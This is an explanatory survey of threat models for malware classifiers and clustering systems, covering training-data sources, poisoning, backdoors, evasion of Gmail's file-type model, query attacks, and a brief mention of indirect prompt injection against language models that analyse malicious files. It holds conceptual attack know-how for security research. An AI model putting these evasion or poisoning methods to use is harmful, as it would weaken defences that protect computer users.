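# Malware classifiers and clustering systems that take in attackers' files: threat models and their realism

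## Where malware detectors and clustering systems get their files

Malware is software written to work against the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords or encrypting documents until the owner pays. Antivirus products traditionally recognise it by signatures, which are patterns that analysts or programs extract from known harmful files. A signature stops matching once the file has changed enough, and malware authors change their files constantly. Researchers have trained statistical models on harmful and harmless programs since at least 2001, and security companies now use such models alongside signatures.

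A malware classifier takes in one file and predicts either whether it is malicious or which malware family it belongs to. A family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour and usually have a common origin. Training a classifier requires many files that already have labels, meaning the correct answers. A malware clustering system takes in a collection of files and groups those that resemble one another. It needs no labels, so it can bring together a family that nobody has named yet, and an analyst can then study a few members of a group instead of every file. Clustering often helps train classifiers, because the name an analyst gives a cluster can become a training label.

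Either way, the system must read files that attackers wrote. Many systems are also trained on such files, and on labels that outsiders can affect, which exposes them in a separate and less obvious way.

### One file, from bytes to a family name

VirusTotal is a website that runs dozens of antivirus engines on any file a visitor submits and shares the verdicts. Its blog post *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes a Windows program that someone submitted under the name Cd5KK.exe.

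A detector normally begins with static analysis, which examines a file without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) set out a widely used method for Windows programs. Its code records the file's size, headers and imported system functions, the size and randomness of each section, the frequency of every byte value, and counts of informative strings such as web addresses. For one file in the EMBER collection, the record lists 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions and 170 strings. The code then turns the record into a fixed-length list of numbers. Function names can be any text, so a hashing step assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) published the current version, which produces 2,568 numbers per file. These numbers, called features, are all that the model receives. Researchers call the set of possible number lists the feature space and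 the set of real files the problem space. Every file yields a list, but it is easy to write down a list that no working program would produce.

Dynamic analysis means running the file in a sandbox, a monitored environment that records what the file does. In one sandbox, Cd5KK.exe copied itself to eight places under the names of Windows components and started one of the copies as "services.exe", which wrote two script files and ran them. The program also set Windows Defender to skip certain folders, and a second sandbox recorded it creating tasks that run whenever someone logs on. On a healthy Windows system, only wininit.exe starts services.exe, so any other parent process is informative by itself. A model can use these events as features, as it does file sizes and imports.

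Static analysis and sandboxing are both incomplete. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues note in *BODMAS* that packing, which compresses or scrambles a program's code, can degrade static analysis, while sandboxes take computing time and some malware stays dormant when it detects one. Behavioural features also depend on the sandbox as well as the file. When VirusTotal's analysts tested a rule about the parent of the Windows process lsass.exe, it matched 19 of 43 clean, signed files, because the sandbox reported an unexpected parent for harmless programs too.

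Of the 76 engines that scanned Cd5KK.exe, 45 flagged it. A single machine-learning classifier would instead output a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of malicious files caught, but also the false positive rate, the share of harmless files wrongly flagged. The baseline model of Joyce and colleagues catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. Many uses require a rate below 0.1%, because an ordinary computer holds many harmless files and users soon switch off a product that deletes them.

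Cd5KK.exe is labelled "trojan.msil/basic". "Trojan" is a broad type of malware and MSIL is the code format of Microsoft's .NET platform, so the label is closer to a description than to a family name. Antivirus companies each follow their own naming conventions, as *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) explains, and a name derived from their verdicts reflects their disagreement. Cd5KK.exe and a second file with the same label both ran a false services.exe, and a clustering system could use that shared behaviour to group them. However, packing makes members of one family look different, and programs from unrelated families look alike when their authors used the same packer or compiler. Naming families is much harder than detecting malware. A baseline model that Joyce and colleagues trained on 2,358 families identified the right one 68% of the time.

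A file is still used after the detector's verdict. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pipeline. A company acquires large volumes of labelled files from outside platforms, may add a smaller collection that its own staff have vetted, extracts features, trains a model and sends it to customers, then repeats the process as new files arrive. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) models the selection of new training files as a decision with three outcomes. The company labels a file harmless, labels it malicious, or leaves it unlabelled, and only labelled files reach the training set. A clustering system has a similar loop, adding new files to existing groups or recomputing the groups when files arrive. At the end of either process, a human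 analyst, or nowadays a language model, may read the file and write up what it does.

### Who can put a file into the collection

The largest security companies collect much of their malware through their own installed products, which report suspicious files and sometimes upload them. Anyone who can get a file onto a machine that runs the product can add it to the company's collection this way. That includes criminals trying to infect the customer and anyone who buys a licence and installs the product on a spare computer.

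Email is even more open. A company that filters an organisation's mail scans every attachment, so anyone who knows an address at the organisation can send the company a file. App stores are less open because a developer must register, often pay a fee, and pass some review, but the store's own scanners receive even the apps it later rejects. Honeypots are machines that researchers deliberately expose to the internet, and anyone who finds one can leave a file on it. Because honeypots have no legitimate users, whatever arrives is probably part of an attack, so they supply plenty of malware and almost no harmless software.

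Companies also exchange files under sharing agreements and buy commercial threat feeds, which are streams of suspicious files or reports gathered from others. Only the supplier can add to such a feed directly, but it may collect files from a public upload page, which would let attackers add files indirectly. Vitale found that live feeds also contain programs accidentally truncated during collection or transmission, which waste sandbox time and pollute datasets.

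Of these sources, multi-engine scanning services are the most open and probably the most influential for research. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file through a browser or by script, and more than 70 scanners and blocklists examine it. The participating companies receive the results and use them to improve their own systems, and paying customers may obtain the file itself. A stranger can thus quickly get a file into many companies' collections without having a relationship with any of them.

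### Writing malware, submitting files, influencing labels

Discussions of attacks on these systems often blur three abilities.

Malware writers choose the bytes of the files that a detector must classify. No design can prevent this, because a detector's job is to classify unknown files. Control over those bytes is all an attacker needs for evasion, which means changing a file so that an already trained system misclassifies it.

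Ordinary malware enters training sets without any effort by its author, once somebody catches it and labels it malicious. An attacker who deliberately submits files that may enter a training or clustering set can also choose which files to send, how many and when, and can include harmless programs. In the scenario of Severi and colleagues, the attacker uploads harmless programs that carry a chosen pattern so that a later model will associate the pattern with harmlessness. How much influence this gives the attacker depends on the collector. A company that trained only on files from its own vetted archive would give outsiders none. A collector that accepts outside files may still reduce an attacker's influence. When Joyce and colleagues built their dataset from VirusTotal submissions, they set a weekly quota for each file type, drew files at random, and discarded near-duplicates of files they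 had already chosen that week. Any particular upload might therefore never be drawn, and many near-identical copies sent in the same week would count roughly as one file.

An attacker's influence over labels depends on who or what assigns them. Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the combined verdict of several independent antivirus engines, so in their threat model the attacker's files are labeled correctly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, reject that assumption and report that small edits to a file can change the verdicts it receives. If a company's own analysts assign the labels, an attacker would need a different kind of deception. VirusTotal also lets its users vote on whether a file is harmful, so if a company used those votes as labels, an attacker could influence them simply by voting.

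An attacker can have one of these abilities without the others. A criminal who writes malware and emails it to a single office controls a file that the office's filter scans, but may have no effect on anyone's training data. A rogue employee at a company that sells labelled files could supply both files and labels without writing any malware. An uploader's abilities can also depend on the upload option. Under VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* option, third parties do not receive the file and the antivirus engines return no verdicts on it, so the upload cannot add the file to partners' collections or get it labelled by those engines.

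### Why companies accept files from strangers

A company could avoid much of this exposure by training only on files it had vetted itself, but this is difficult, partly because of the number of files involved. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, put the training sets of commercial models at tens to hundreds of millions of files, and specialists can examine only a small fraction of those by hand.

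New files also arrive faster than people can read them. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. The average rose to 522,000 in 2026, according to *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. Other published figures are weaker. Dolejš and colleagues cite 560,000 a day from a statistics page of the security vendor Huntress. The testing institute AV-TEST says on its page *Malware* that it registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, but a copy of the page from July 2022 contains the identical sentence, so the figure can hardly be a fresh count. All these figures count files rather than separately developed malware, and malware authors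 generate many variants from one code base.

Another reason is variety, especially in harmless software. Severi and colleagues point out that a detector will encounter custom programs, many versions of popular software and the output of different compilers on customers' machines. Honeypots and malware exchanges supply none of these. Anderson and Roth describe a free classifier, once released by Adobe, that lacked this variety in its training data. It was trained on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, and the harmless ones came largely from Windows itself. Critics suggested that the model had learned to separate Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it flagged a great many harmless programs and missed a lot of malware.

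The files a system receives also change over time, and this drift makes an old model less accurate. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues trained a classifier on files from 2017 and 2018, set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on each month from October 2019 to September 2020. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged files that are malicious, was 98.6% on held-back files from the original period and 92.1% in the final month. The decline was uneven, and the score was still 97.8% in June 2020. New malware families were part of the problem. A second model, trained only on files from about one month, missed 43% of the October 2019 malware from families absent from its training set, but only 3.4% of the malware from families in the training set. That gap was much smaller in later months.

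Retraining on a small number of new files helped. When Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues labelled 1% of each month's files and added them to the older classifier's training set, its F1 score stayed above 97% throughout. Their monthly sets held between 6,212 and 12,399 files, so 1% is between 62 and 124 files. A company could perhaps vet that many by hand, though a commercial product that handles far more varied files would need more. Who chooses the files also matters if about a hundred well-chosen labels can noticeably improve a model.

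How often a model needs retraining is less clear. Joyce and colleagues found that their classifiers held up well on files from the twelve weeks after the training period, but did worse on families that first appeared in those weeks. This suggests that a company could deal with most new files slowly, and that the urgent ones are those from unfamiliar families, which it has the least evidence to label.

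### How researchers built the public datasets

Most academic experiments rely on a few public datasets of Windows programs, and few use a company's own collection. How the datasets' creators collected and labelled the files limits what the experiments can show.

| Dataset | Size and period | Origin of the files | Rule for malicious and harmless | Family names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first release | 1.1 million files, up to December 2017 | A large corpus of Windows files, with the labelled ones also available on VirusTotal | Malicious if more than 40 engines flagged the file, harmless if none did | None |
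| SOREL-20M | 19.7 million files, January 2017 to April 2019 | The security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs | Labels that the companies derived from several sources | None, but tags for behaviour |
| BODMAS | 134,435 files; malware from August 2019 to September 2020, harmless files from 2007 on | A security company's internal database | The company's own classification | 581 families, mostly from antivirus verdicts, about 1% from manual analysis |
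| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million files in six formats, September 2023 to December 2024 | New submissions to VirusTotal | Malicious if at least five unrelated engines flagged the file, harmless if none did after 30 days or more | 6,787 families, from antivirus verdicts |

Even the largest of these is small by commercial standards. EMBER2024 contains 1.6 million malicious files gathered over 64 weeks, which is as many as Kaspersky detects in a little over three days.

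The labelling rules matter more than the totals. For EMBER, Anderson and Roth required more than 40 detections to ensure that their malicious files really were malicious, and they acknowledge that this made the dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues required only five engines to flag a file, but counted only engines with no known relationship, because companies license each other's technology and copy each other's verdicts. They discarded files with too many detections to count as benign and too few to count as malicious, so their dataset leaves out files that two or three engines flag, the kind a working detector is most likely to get wrong. Harang and Rudd criticised EMBER's simple threshold and combined several sources to label SOREL-20M, although Yang, Wang and colleagues count both SOREL-20M and BODMAS among the datasets with less transparent labelling.

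Family names are less reliable. For the 2018 release of EMBER, a tool called AVClass extracted a family name for each malicious file from its VirusTotal report (Loi, Borile and Ucci, *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning*, 2021). Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues found 8,417 files in a family called "high". This error, which involved no attacker, apparently arose because AVClass treated part of the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)" as a family name. EMBER2024 uses a newer tool, ClarAVy, which attaches a confidence score to each name and leaves about 16% of the malicious files in the dataset's training and test sets without a family.

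Legal restrictions also limit what the datasets can include, because most harmless programs are under copyright and VirusTotal forbids its customers to pass files on. EMBER and EMBER2024 therefore contain features and file fingerprints but no programs, while SOREL-20M and BODMAS include the malware but leave out the harmless files. Sophos and ReversingLabs altered two header fields in each SOREL-20M sample so that it would not run. Researchers who want to modify real harmless programs have to find them elsewhere. Dolejš and colleagues, for instance, combined EMBER2024's features with a separate collection whose harmless half came from standard operating-system installations, the same narrow kind of sample that seems to have spoiled Adobe's classifier.

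EMBER2024 also records how labels change without anyone tampering with them. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first but that at least five unrelated engines flagged a month or more later. Applying the same rule to the first day's verdicts would have put all 6,315 into a training set as harmless software. Their baseline models do poorly on these files, much worse than on malware from families missing from the training set.

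## How a threat model for these systems is stated and tested for realism

A threat model describes in writing the attacker that a system should withstand. Without one, a 90% success rate for an attack means little, because it depends on what the experimenters allowed the attacker to know and do. Much of the research on malware classifiers and clustering uses some version of a four-part model that a group at the University of Cagliari developed in the early 2010s for any machine-learning system that faces attackers, including spam filters and fingerprint readers.

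### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a classifier's attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal is what the attacker wants to go wrong and for which files. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters and any feedback, such as verdicts on files the attacker submits. Capability covers whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the files given to the trained model, how many files the attacker controls, and which features of those files can change and by how much. The threat model assumes a rational attacker, so the strategy is whatever best serves the goal within the limits of the attacker's knowledge and capability.

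Designers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a held-back portion of the collected data, which assumes that future files will resemble past ones. An opponent deliberately breaks that assumption, so Biggio and colleagues argue that designers should simulate plausible attacks before deployment. They also advise designers to assume that very little about the system will stay secret.

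Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, adapted the model to clustering. A clustering system has no separate stage at which a finished model judges new files, so an attacker can affect the result only by changing the data that the system groups. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, then applied the model to malware. Both clustering papers write the attacker's problem as follows:

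maximise E[g(A′; θ)] subject to A′ in Ω(A)

Here A is the set of files the attacker starts with, for instance ten malicious programs. It can be empty if the attacker can make files from scratch that need not do any harm. A′ is the set the attacker actually sends, after any changes. Ω(A) contains every set the attacker could produce from A, so it expresses the attacker's capability. For example, it might allow at most 50 files, each of which must still work. θ stands for the relevant facts about the target, such as the other files in the collection, the algorithm and its settings. The function g scores how well A′ serves the attacker's goal against a system described by θ. Since the attacker may be unsure of θ, E averages g over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely the attacker thinks each one is.

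Many experiments give the attacker perfect knowledge in order to find the worst case, so their results are an upper limit on what a less informed attacker with the same abilities could expect. Suppose an attacker thinks a company is equally likely to group files by behaviour or by structure, and can send one of two sets of files. The first set would cause the company to misplace 100 other files if it groups by behaviour and none if it groups by structure, an average of 50. The second would cause it to misplace 60 in either case. The uncertain attacker sends the second set, while an attacker who knows that the company groups by behaviour sends the first and causes it to misplace 100.

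### Integrity, availability and privacy

The Cagliari model sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage and by scope, which is either targeted (particular files) or indiscriminate (any file).

An integrity violation lets something harmful through while the system otherwise works normally. A criminal who alters one ransomware program until a detector labels it harmless has committed a targeted integrity violation. Someone who sells a tool that does the same for any customer's malware is attempting an indiscriminate one.

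Availability violations make the system useless to the people who rely on it. An indiscriminate attack might poison a detector's training data until it flags so much ordinary software that customers switch it off. A targeted attack might cause the detector to flag a single company's installer.

Privacy violations reveal confidential information. An attacker might query a detector to find out whether a particular document was in its training set, which could reveal that the document's owner had been attacked. The attacker might also estimate what share of the whole training set came from banks.

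These definitions need some adjustment for clustering, which has no built-in classes of harmful and harmless files. In their clustering paper, Biggio and colleagues define an integrity violation as moving chosen files into a different group while leaving the other groups nearly unchanged. An attacker with a new malware family might do this to hide it inside an old family that analysts no longer study. An availability violation worsens the grouping as a whole, and a privacy violation extracts information about the system's users from the clusters.

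The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the same three violations in its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier and divides attacker capability into six items: control of training data, control of the model, control of the files under test, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a limit on control over labels. The table classifies the main attacks on malware systems under this scheme.

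| Attack | Violation | NIST identifier | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a trained detector | Integrity | NISTAML.022, or .025 if black-box | Control of the file under test, plus queries if black-box |
| Poisoning that causes errors on a few chosen files | Integrity | NISTAML.024 | Control of some training files |
| Backdoor | Integrity | NISTAML.023, or .021 if clean-label | Control of some training files and of the later file that carries the pattern |
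| Clean-label poisoning | Integrity or availability | NISTAML.012 | Control of some training files but not of their labels |
| Poisoning that spoils verdicts or clusters in general | Availability | NISTAML.013 | Control of some training files |
| Copying a detector through its answers | Privacy | NISTAML.031 | Queries |
| Finding out whether a file was in the training set | Privacy | NISTAML.033 | Queries |

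The taxonomy has a separate branch for generative AI, which includes indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), where an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read. A malicious file containing text aimed at a language model that analyzes it falls into this category.

The two schemes seem to disagree about defamation. Biggio and colleagues normally treat the flagging of a harmless program as a sign of an availability violation, because legitimate users lose access to something. NIST reserves availability for attacks that disrupt access to the AI system itself, and lists poisoning aimed at a few chosen files under integrity. A study of defamation could therefore appear under either heading, so it is clearer to state which files the system misjudges and in which direction.

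Vassilev and colleagues describe three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers to queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the features but not the model, for example.

### A list of numbers is not a program

Researchers usually solve the formula for features, so the result is a list of numbers that would mislead the model. The attacker still has to build a file that yields those numbers, a difficulty the formula doesn't show.

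In image recognition this step is easy, since an attacker can set each pixel independently and any grid of pixel values is a picture. A program's features, however, depend on one another and on what the program does. One EMBER record from the previous section lists 41 imported functions. A mathematical search might find that a count of 38.6 would look more harmless, but no file can import 38.6 functions, and a program that lost two or three of its imports might not start. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that monitor behaviour, makes the same contrast with images, since altered malware must remain a valid program that runs.

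*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) is the standard treatment of this gap. It lists four constraints that researchers should state for any attack on real files.

Available transformations are the changes an attacker can make automatically, which might include adding code but not removing it. Preserved semantics means the altered file still does what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to define preserved semantics through a set of tests that both versions pass. Plausibility means the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Robustness to preprocessing means the change survives any ordinary clean-up before the file reaches the model. An earlier attack on Android detectors was not robust to preprocessing. It added entries such as permissions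 to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app may do, and a defender could undo the attack by discarding permissions the app never used.

How much each constraint matters depends on the attack. Plausibility may hardly matter for malware that a criminal sends to thousands of strangers, since nobody will read its code before it runs. It matters much more for a poisoning file that must get past an analyst who vets training data.

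Meeting the constraints also causes changes that the attacker did not want. An attacker who copies a harmless function into a malicious app must also copy whatever that function needs, which alters other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these altered features side-effect features. If x is the original list of features, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the model receives x + δ + η. The side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who usually cannot calculate them in advance.

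They also proved two results about how far experiments on features alone can be trusted. First, an attack with real files can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the model, so proving that no such change exists would rule out the real attack. Second, a successful change to the features guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce a valid file for every permitted combination of feature values, which is nearly true of images but rarely true of programs.

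Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two attacks on a Windows detector that converts each file into an image and retrains every month to keep up with drift. A white-box attack that slightly altered the image values, without building any file, succeeded every time. An attack that rewrote working programs, with access only to the detector's score, succeeded 13% of the time on average. The need for a working file explains only part of this gap, because the two attackers also differed in knowledge. Rewriting programs is not always so weak, since the same method succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes.

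Li and colleagues trained some versions of the detector to resist rewritten programs, but these still failed every time against changes to the image values. Training against changes to the image values gave no consistent protection against rewritten programs. A claim that a detector is robust therefore applies only to the kind of attacker it was tested against.

### Why small changes matter little for malware

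Experiments on images usually limit the size of the attacker's change, for instance by capping how far any pixel's value can differ from the original. Some malware research has adopted this kind of limit for features or bytes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for limiting how much an attacker may change an image. The correct answer depends on what a person sees in the picture, so too large a change alters it. People also often see the same picture as the machine and would notice heavy distortion. Neither reason applies to malware. A program is malicious if it does harm, however many of its bytes have changed, and victims do not look at the bytes. Malware authors have long used encryption and equivalent code to produce variants that differ almost entirely.

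Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to small changes in the defender's feature space. They also questioned the usual experiment, in which experimenters give the attacker a random malicious file to alter, because a real malware author can write any new program that does the intended harm. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (2025) presents as realistic a threat model that requires altered malware to keep working but still caps the numerical size of the change.

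A limit on how many features an attacker may change can make a defence look better than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android detector called DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. They had full knowledge of both detectors and moved code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Every altered app that their tool managed to build evaded the detector it was meant for. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the resulting apps differed little in size and other general statistics from those that evaded DREBIN, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds, so counting features overstated the attacker's extra work. The perfect success rate leaves out apps on which the tool crashed, and the researchers checked that altered apps still worked only by installing and starting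 them.

Measuring the size of a change still has some uses. Nasr and colleagues report the number of changed bytes because it helps to compare defences, and because a model that fails after a tiny change is evidently fragile. A size limit can also have a practical reason, such as a maximum attachment size. Instead of limiting size, *REPLICANT* (2026) defines capability as a finite list of changes that preserve a program's behaviour. This writes out Ω(A) directly, and anyone can check whether a real attacker could make each change on the list.

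### Five questions about realism

A study can state its threat model completely and still describe an attacker who does not exist. The four parts suggest five questions that make this easier to notice:

1. Can the attacker get a chosen file to the part of the system under attack?
2. Does the file enter the training or clustering set?
3. Who or what assigns its label?
4. What does the attacker know, and what feedback does the system give?
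5. Is there a cheaper way to the same end?

Capability involves three separate steps (reach, entry and labels), and an attack can fail at any of them. Asking about cost is a way to test the assumption that the attacker is rational.

An attack that changes only numerical features is usually unrealistic, because outsiders can normally send a detector only files, not the features computed from them. Other defences may also screen a file before it reaches the model. Nasr and colleagues describe Gmail as first scanning a file for known signatures, then using a model to identify its type, and then passing it to a scanner for that type. To study the model, they had to assume that a new malicious file would pass the signature scan.

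Poisoning, unlike evasion, requires the attacker's files to enter the training data. *RAMP* (2026), a study of clean-label backdoors, assumes that the attacker can place a limited number of files in the data that a company uses to update its detector. The experiment begins after the company has selected its files, so it does not test whether the attacker's files would be selected. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, although they also list a few documented cases.

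The same taxonomy describes clean-label poisoning as a realistic threat for malware classification, since attackers can submit files to platforms where antivirus engines label them. Severi and colleagues make the same assumption about labels, but Yang and colleagues dispute it. Whether the assumption holds may well depend on whether a company relies on one engine or requires several to agree.

A threat model needs to describe the attacker's feedback with particular care because papers use "black-box" for very different attackers. In *RAMP*, the attacker can query the detector before the update and see its scores. In the work of Li and colleagues, the attacker also sees scores and knows what type of features the detector uses. The black-box attacker in *Tarallo* has no access to the target and practises on a substitute model. In the work of Yang and colleagues, the attacker sees the labels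 that antivirus engines assign but knows nothing about the detector later trained on those labels.

A score is much more useful to an attacker than a verdict, because it shows whether each small change helped. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini suggested that attackers facing real malware detectors have almost no ability to query them and do not know the features or the model. That probably underestimates attackers when anyone can buy the product and test files on a spare computer, though such a product may return only a verdict.

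White-box knowledge can be realistic too. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, the file-type model in Gmail, Google had already published a copy with the same parameters as the one in use. White-box attacks are also worth studying where no outsider could mount them. *REPLICANT* points out that defenders hardening their own model have full access to it and should test it against the strongest realistic attacker available.

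Gilmer and colleagues use a stop sign to compare the effort of an attack with that of simpler alternatives. Researchers have altered signs so that a vision system misreads them, which takes effort and expertise, but a vandal could simply knock the sign over. For malware, it is often easier to pack or rewrite the program until it passes, without studying the model. The more technical attack can also be the easier one. Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading Gmail's file-type model is easier than hiding malicious behaviour from the specialised scanner behind it, because a misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner.

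### An invented attack

Suppose a software company wants an antivirus product to flag a rival's backup program. It plans to use a multi-engine scanning service to upload malicious files that share many features with the rival's installer. The antivirus company would collect these files and retrain its detector on them, and the detector would then treat the shared features as signs of malware. The attacker's goal is targeted defamation. The attacker knows nothing about the model, can add files but not choose their labels, and must decide which features the files should share with the installer.

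The attacker's files can plausibly reach the antivirus company, because it collects from a service that accepts files from anyone. The labels are realistic too, since the uploaded files really are malicious and the engines need only label them correctly. The attacker gets some limited feedback by installing the product and checking whether it flags the installer, but each check means waiting for the next update. The plan looks weak on effort, since false complaints or bad reviews might hurt the rival's sales with far less work. These easier options make the attack less likely, but they would not stop someone who tried it anyway.

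It remains to check whether enough of the attacker's files would enter the training set. Suppose the attacker's own tests suggest that 500 of these files must be in the set, and the antivirus company keeps one upload in twenty at random. Uploading 2,000 files would then place only about 100 in the set, but uploading 10,000 would place about 500. Random selection means the attacker must upload about 20 times as many files, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

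Suppose instead that the company trains only on malicious files that its product has found on at least 50 customers' computers. None of the 10,000 uploads qualifies. The service still accepts the files, the engines still label them as the attacker hoped, and the attacker can still check the product after every update, but the detector is never trained on any of them. An experiment that placed the 500 files directly in the training set could succeed completely, but its result would not apply to this company. The attacker would have to get the files onto 50 computers that run the product, which is a different attack that requires different resources and carries a greater risk of being caught.

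## Altering a malicious file to mislead a deployed detector

Attackers always control the files they use for evasion, so whether an attack is realistic depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the detector, what feedback the detector gives, and how much work the attack takes compared with writing different malware. It also depends on the rest of the product, because another detector may also check a file that misleads the first.

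### Gmail and its file-type model

Nasr and colleagues studied evasion of Gmail's attachment scanning. Thorough scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so after a signature check Gmail picks a specialised scanner based on the file's type. Magika, a neural network from Google, is one of the components that identify the type. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and assigns the file one of 113 types. Google has said that Magika's accuracy allowed it to send 11% more files to specialised document scanners. Magika only identifies file types, but if it misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that does not check for PDF-specific threats.

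Attackers rarely have a copy of the model they face, but Google had published Magika. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the same version and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with their own copy's. An outsider with an email account could probably have made the same check. White-box access let them calculate which bytes most affected Magika's output without sending anything to Gmail during the search. Magika's developers had already acknowledged that they had not designed it to resist such attacks.

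Nasr and colleagues first altered files without requiring that they still open. On 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika name the wrong type 90% of the time. They then worked with seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only bytes that a file can lose without breaking, such as those in comments. Reaching 90% now took thirteen bytes, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes. These percentages measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often Gmail delivered a malicious file. The files in the proof of concept were the only ones that the researchers confirmed were still malicious after the changes.

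They demonstrated one successful delivery through the whole pipeline, under several conditions. They started from a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not stop it. Their changes had to mislead older file-type tools as well as Magika. They also had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. They had permission from the Gmail team and sent nothing to other users.

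The delivered PDF is good evidence that a misrouted file could get through, but one file is not enough to estimate how often. Most of the conditions would be fairly easy for a criminal to meet, since malware authors routinely produce files that signatures do not yet match. The missing file extension is a more serious obstacle. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, still opened the file in its PDF viewer, but on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the recipient to rename it, which would make some recipients suspicious. Google has since changed the model in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that the attacks no longer work.

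### Evasion rates on research models

Most published evasion rates come from testing a single model on a researcher's own computer. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report two of the highest. They collected one set of Windows malware sorted by family and another sorted by type, such as trojan or spyware. They altered each file with five automatic tools in six configurations, and generally kept the version that a classifier trained on the 2018 EMBER data scored as least suspicious. In the family set, 98.35% of the altered files evaded this classifier, as did 92.20% of those in the type set.

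Both percentages exclude files that the classifier missed before anyone altered them. It detected 18,750 of the 44,607 original files in the family set, or 42.1%, and 73.4% of those in the type set. An attacker with a random file from the family set would therefore have evaded the classifier more than half the time without altering the file. The newer EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6% of the same originals, and the tools had little success against it. The high rates are valid, but they apply to a 2018 model that already missed much of this malware.

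The attacker in this experiment also had unusually good feedback. It used the target classifier to check progress in three of the six configurations, and relied on the classifier's scores for the final choice among versions. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered programs still worked. The tools are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, but they can fail. One returned an identical program for different inputs 2,143 times in the type set, an error the researchers found and corrected. They also used their altered files to poison training data, which is a separate attack.

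When Košťál and Jureček submitted a sample of the altered files to VirusTotal, most of the ten leading antivirus engines they selected resisted well, but some of the other engines were easy to mislead. These results may not match how the products perform for customers, because the engines on VirusTotal can run with different settings from the products on sale, for example without analysis on the antivirus company's servers.

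A commercial product can also check a file against information on the company's servers and watch what the program does once it starts. The evasion rate against a static classifier does not account for either defence. Changing a few bytes that the program never uses may mislead a static model, but it does not change the behaviour that a monitor records. Behavioural monitoring is therefore harder to evade, though not impossible. *Tarallo* altered real malware to mislead behavioural detectors and, for each method of attack, ran every altered program five times in a sandbox. Attacks that took several recorded runs into account did better than those based on one, and success also depended on the detector's threshold.

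### Learning from a detector's answers

An attacker without a copy of the model can use a query attack, submitting altered files to the detector and revising them based on its verdicts. How realistic this is depends on how many verdicts the attacker can collect before someone notices or a query limit applies.

An attacker can evade a detector with few submissions. *REPLICANT* trained a program by trial and error to disguise Android malware. At each step, the program either adds a fragment of code from a harmless app or submits the result to the detector, which returns only a verdict. The researchers trained the program against their own substitute detectors, then tested it on other detectors. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, 78.8% of the malware evaded the target within 20 submissions. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the rate was 96.6%, with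 an average of 3.6 submissions.

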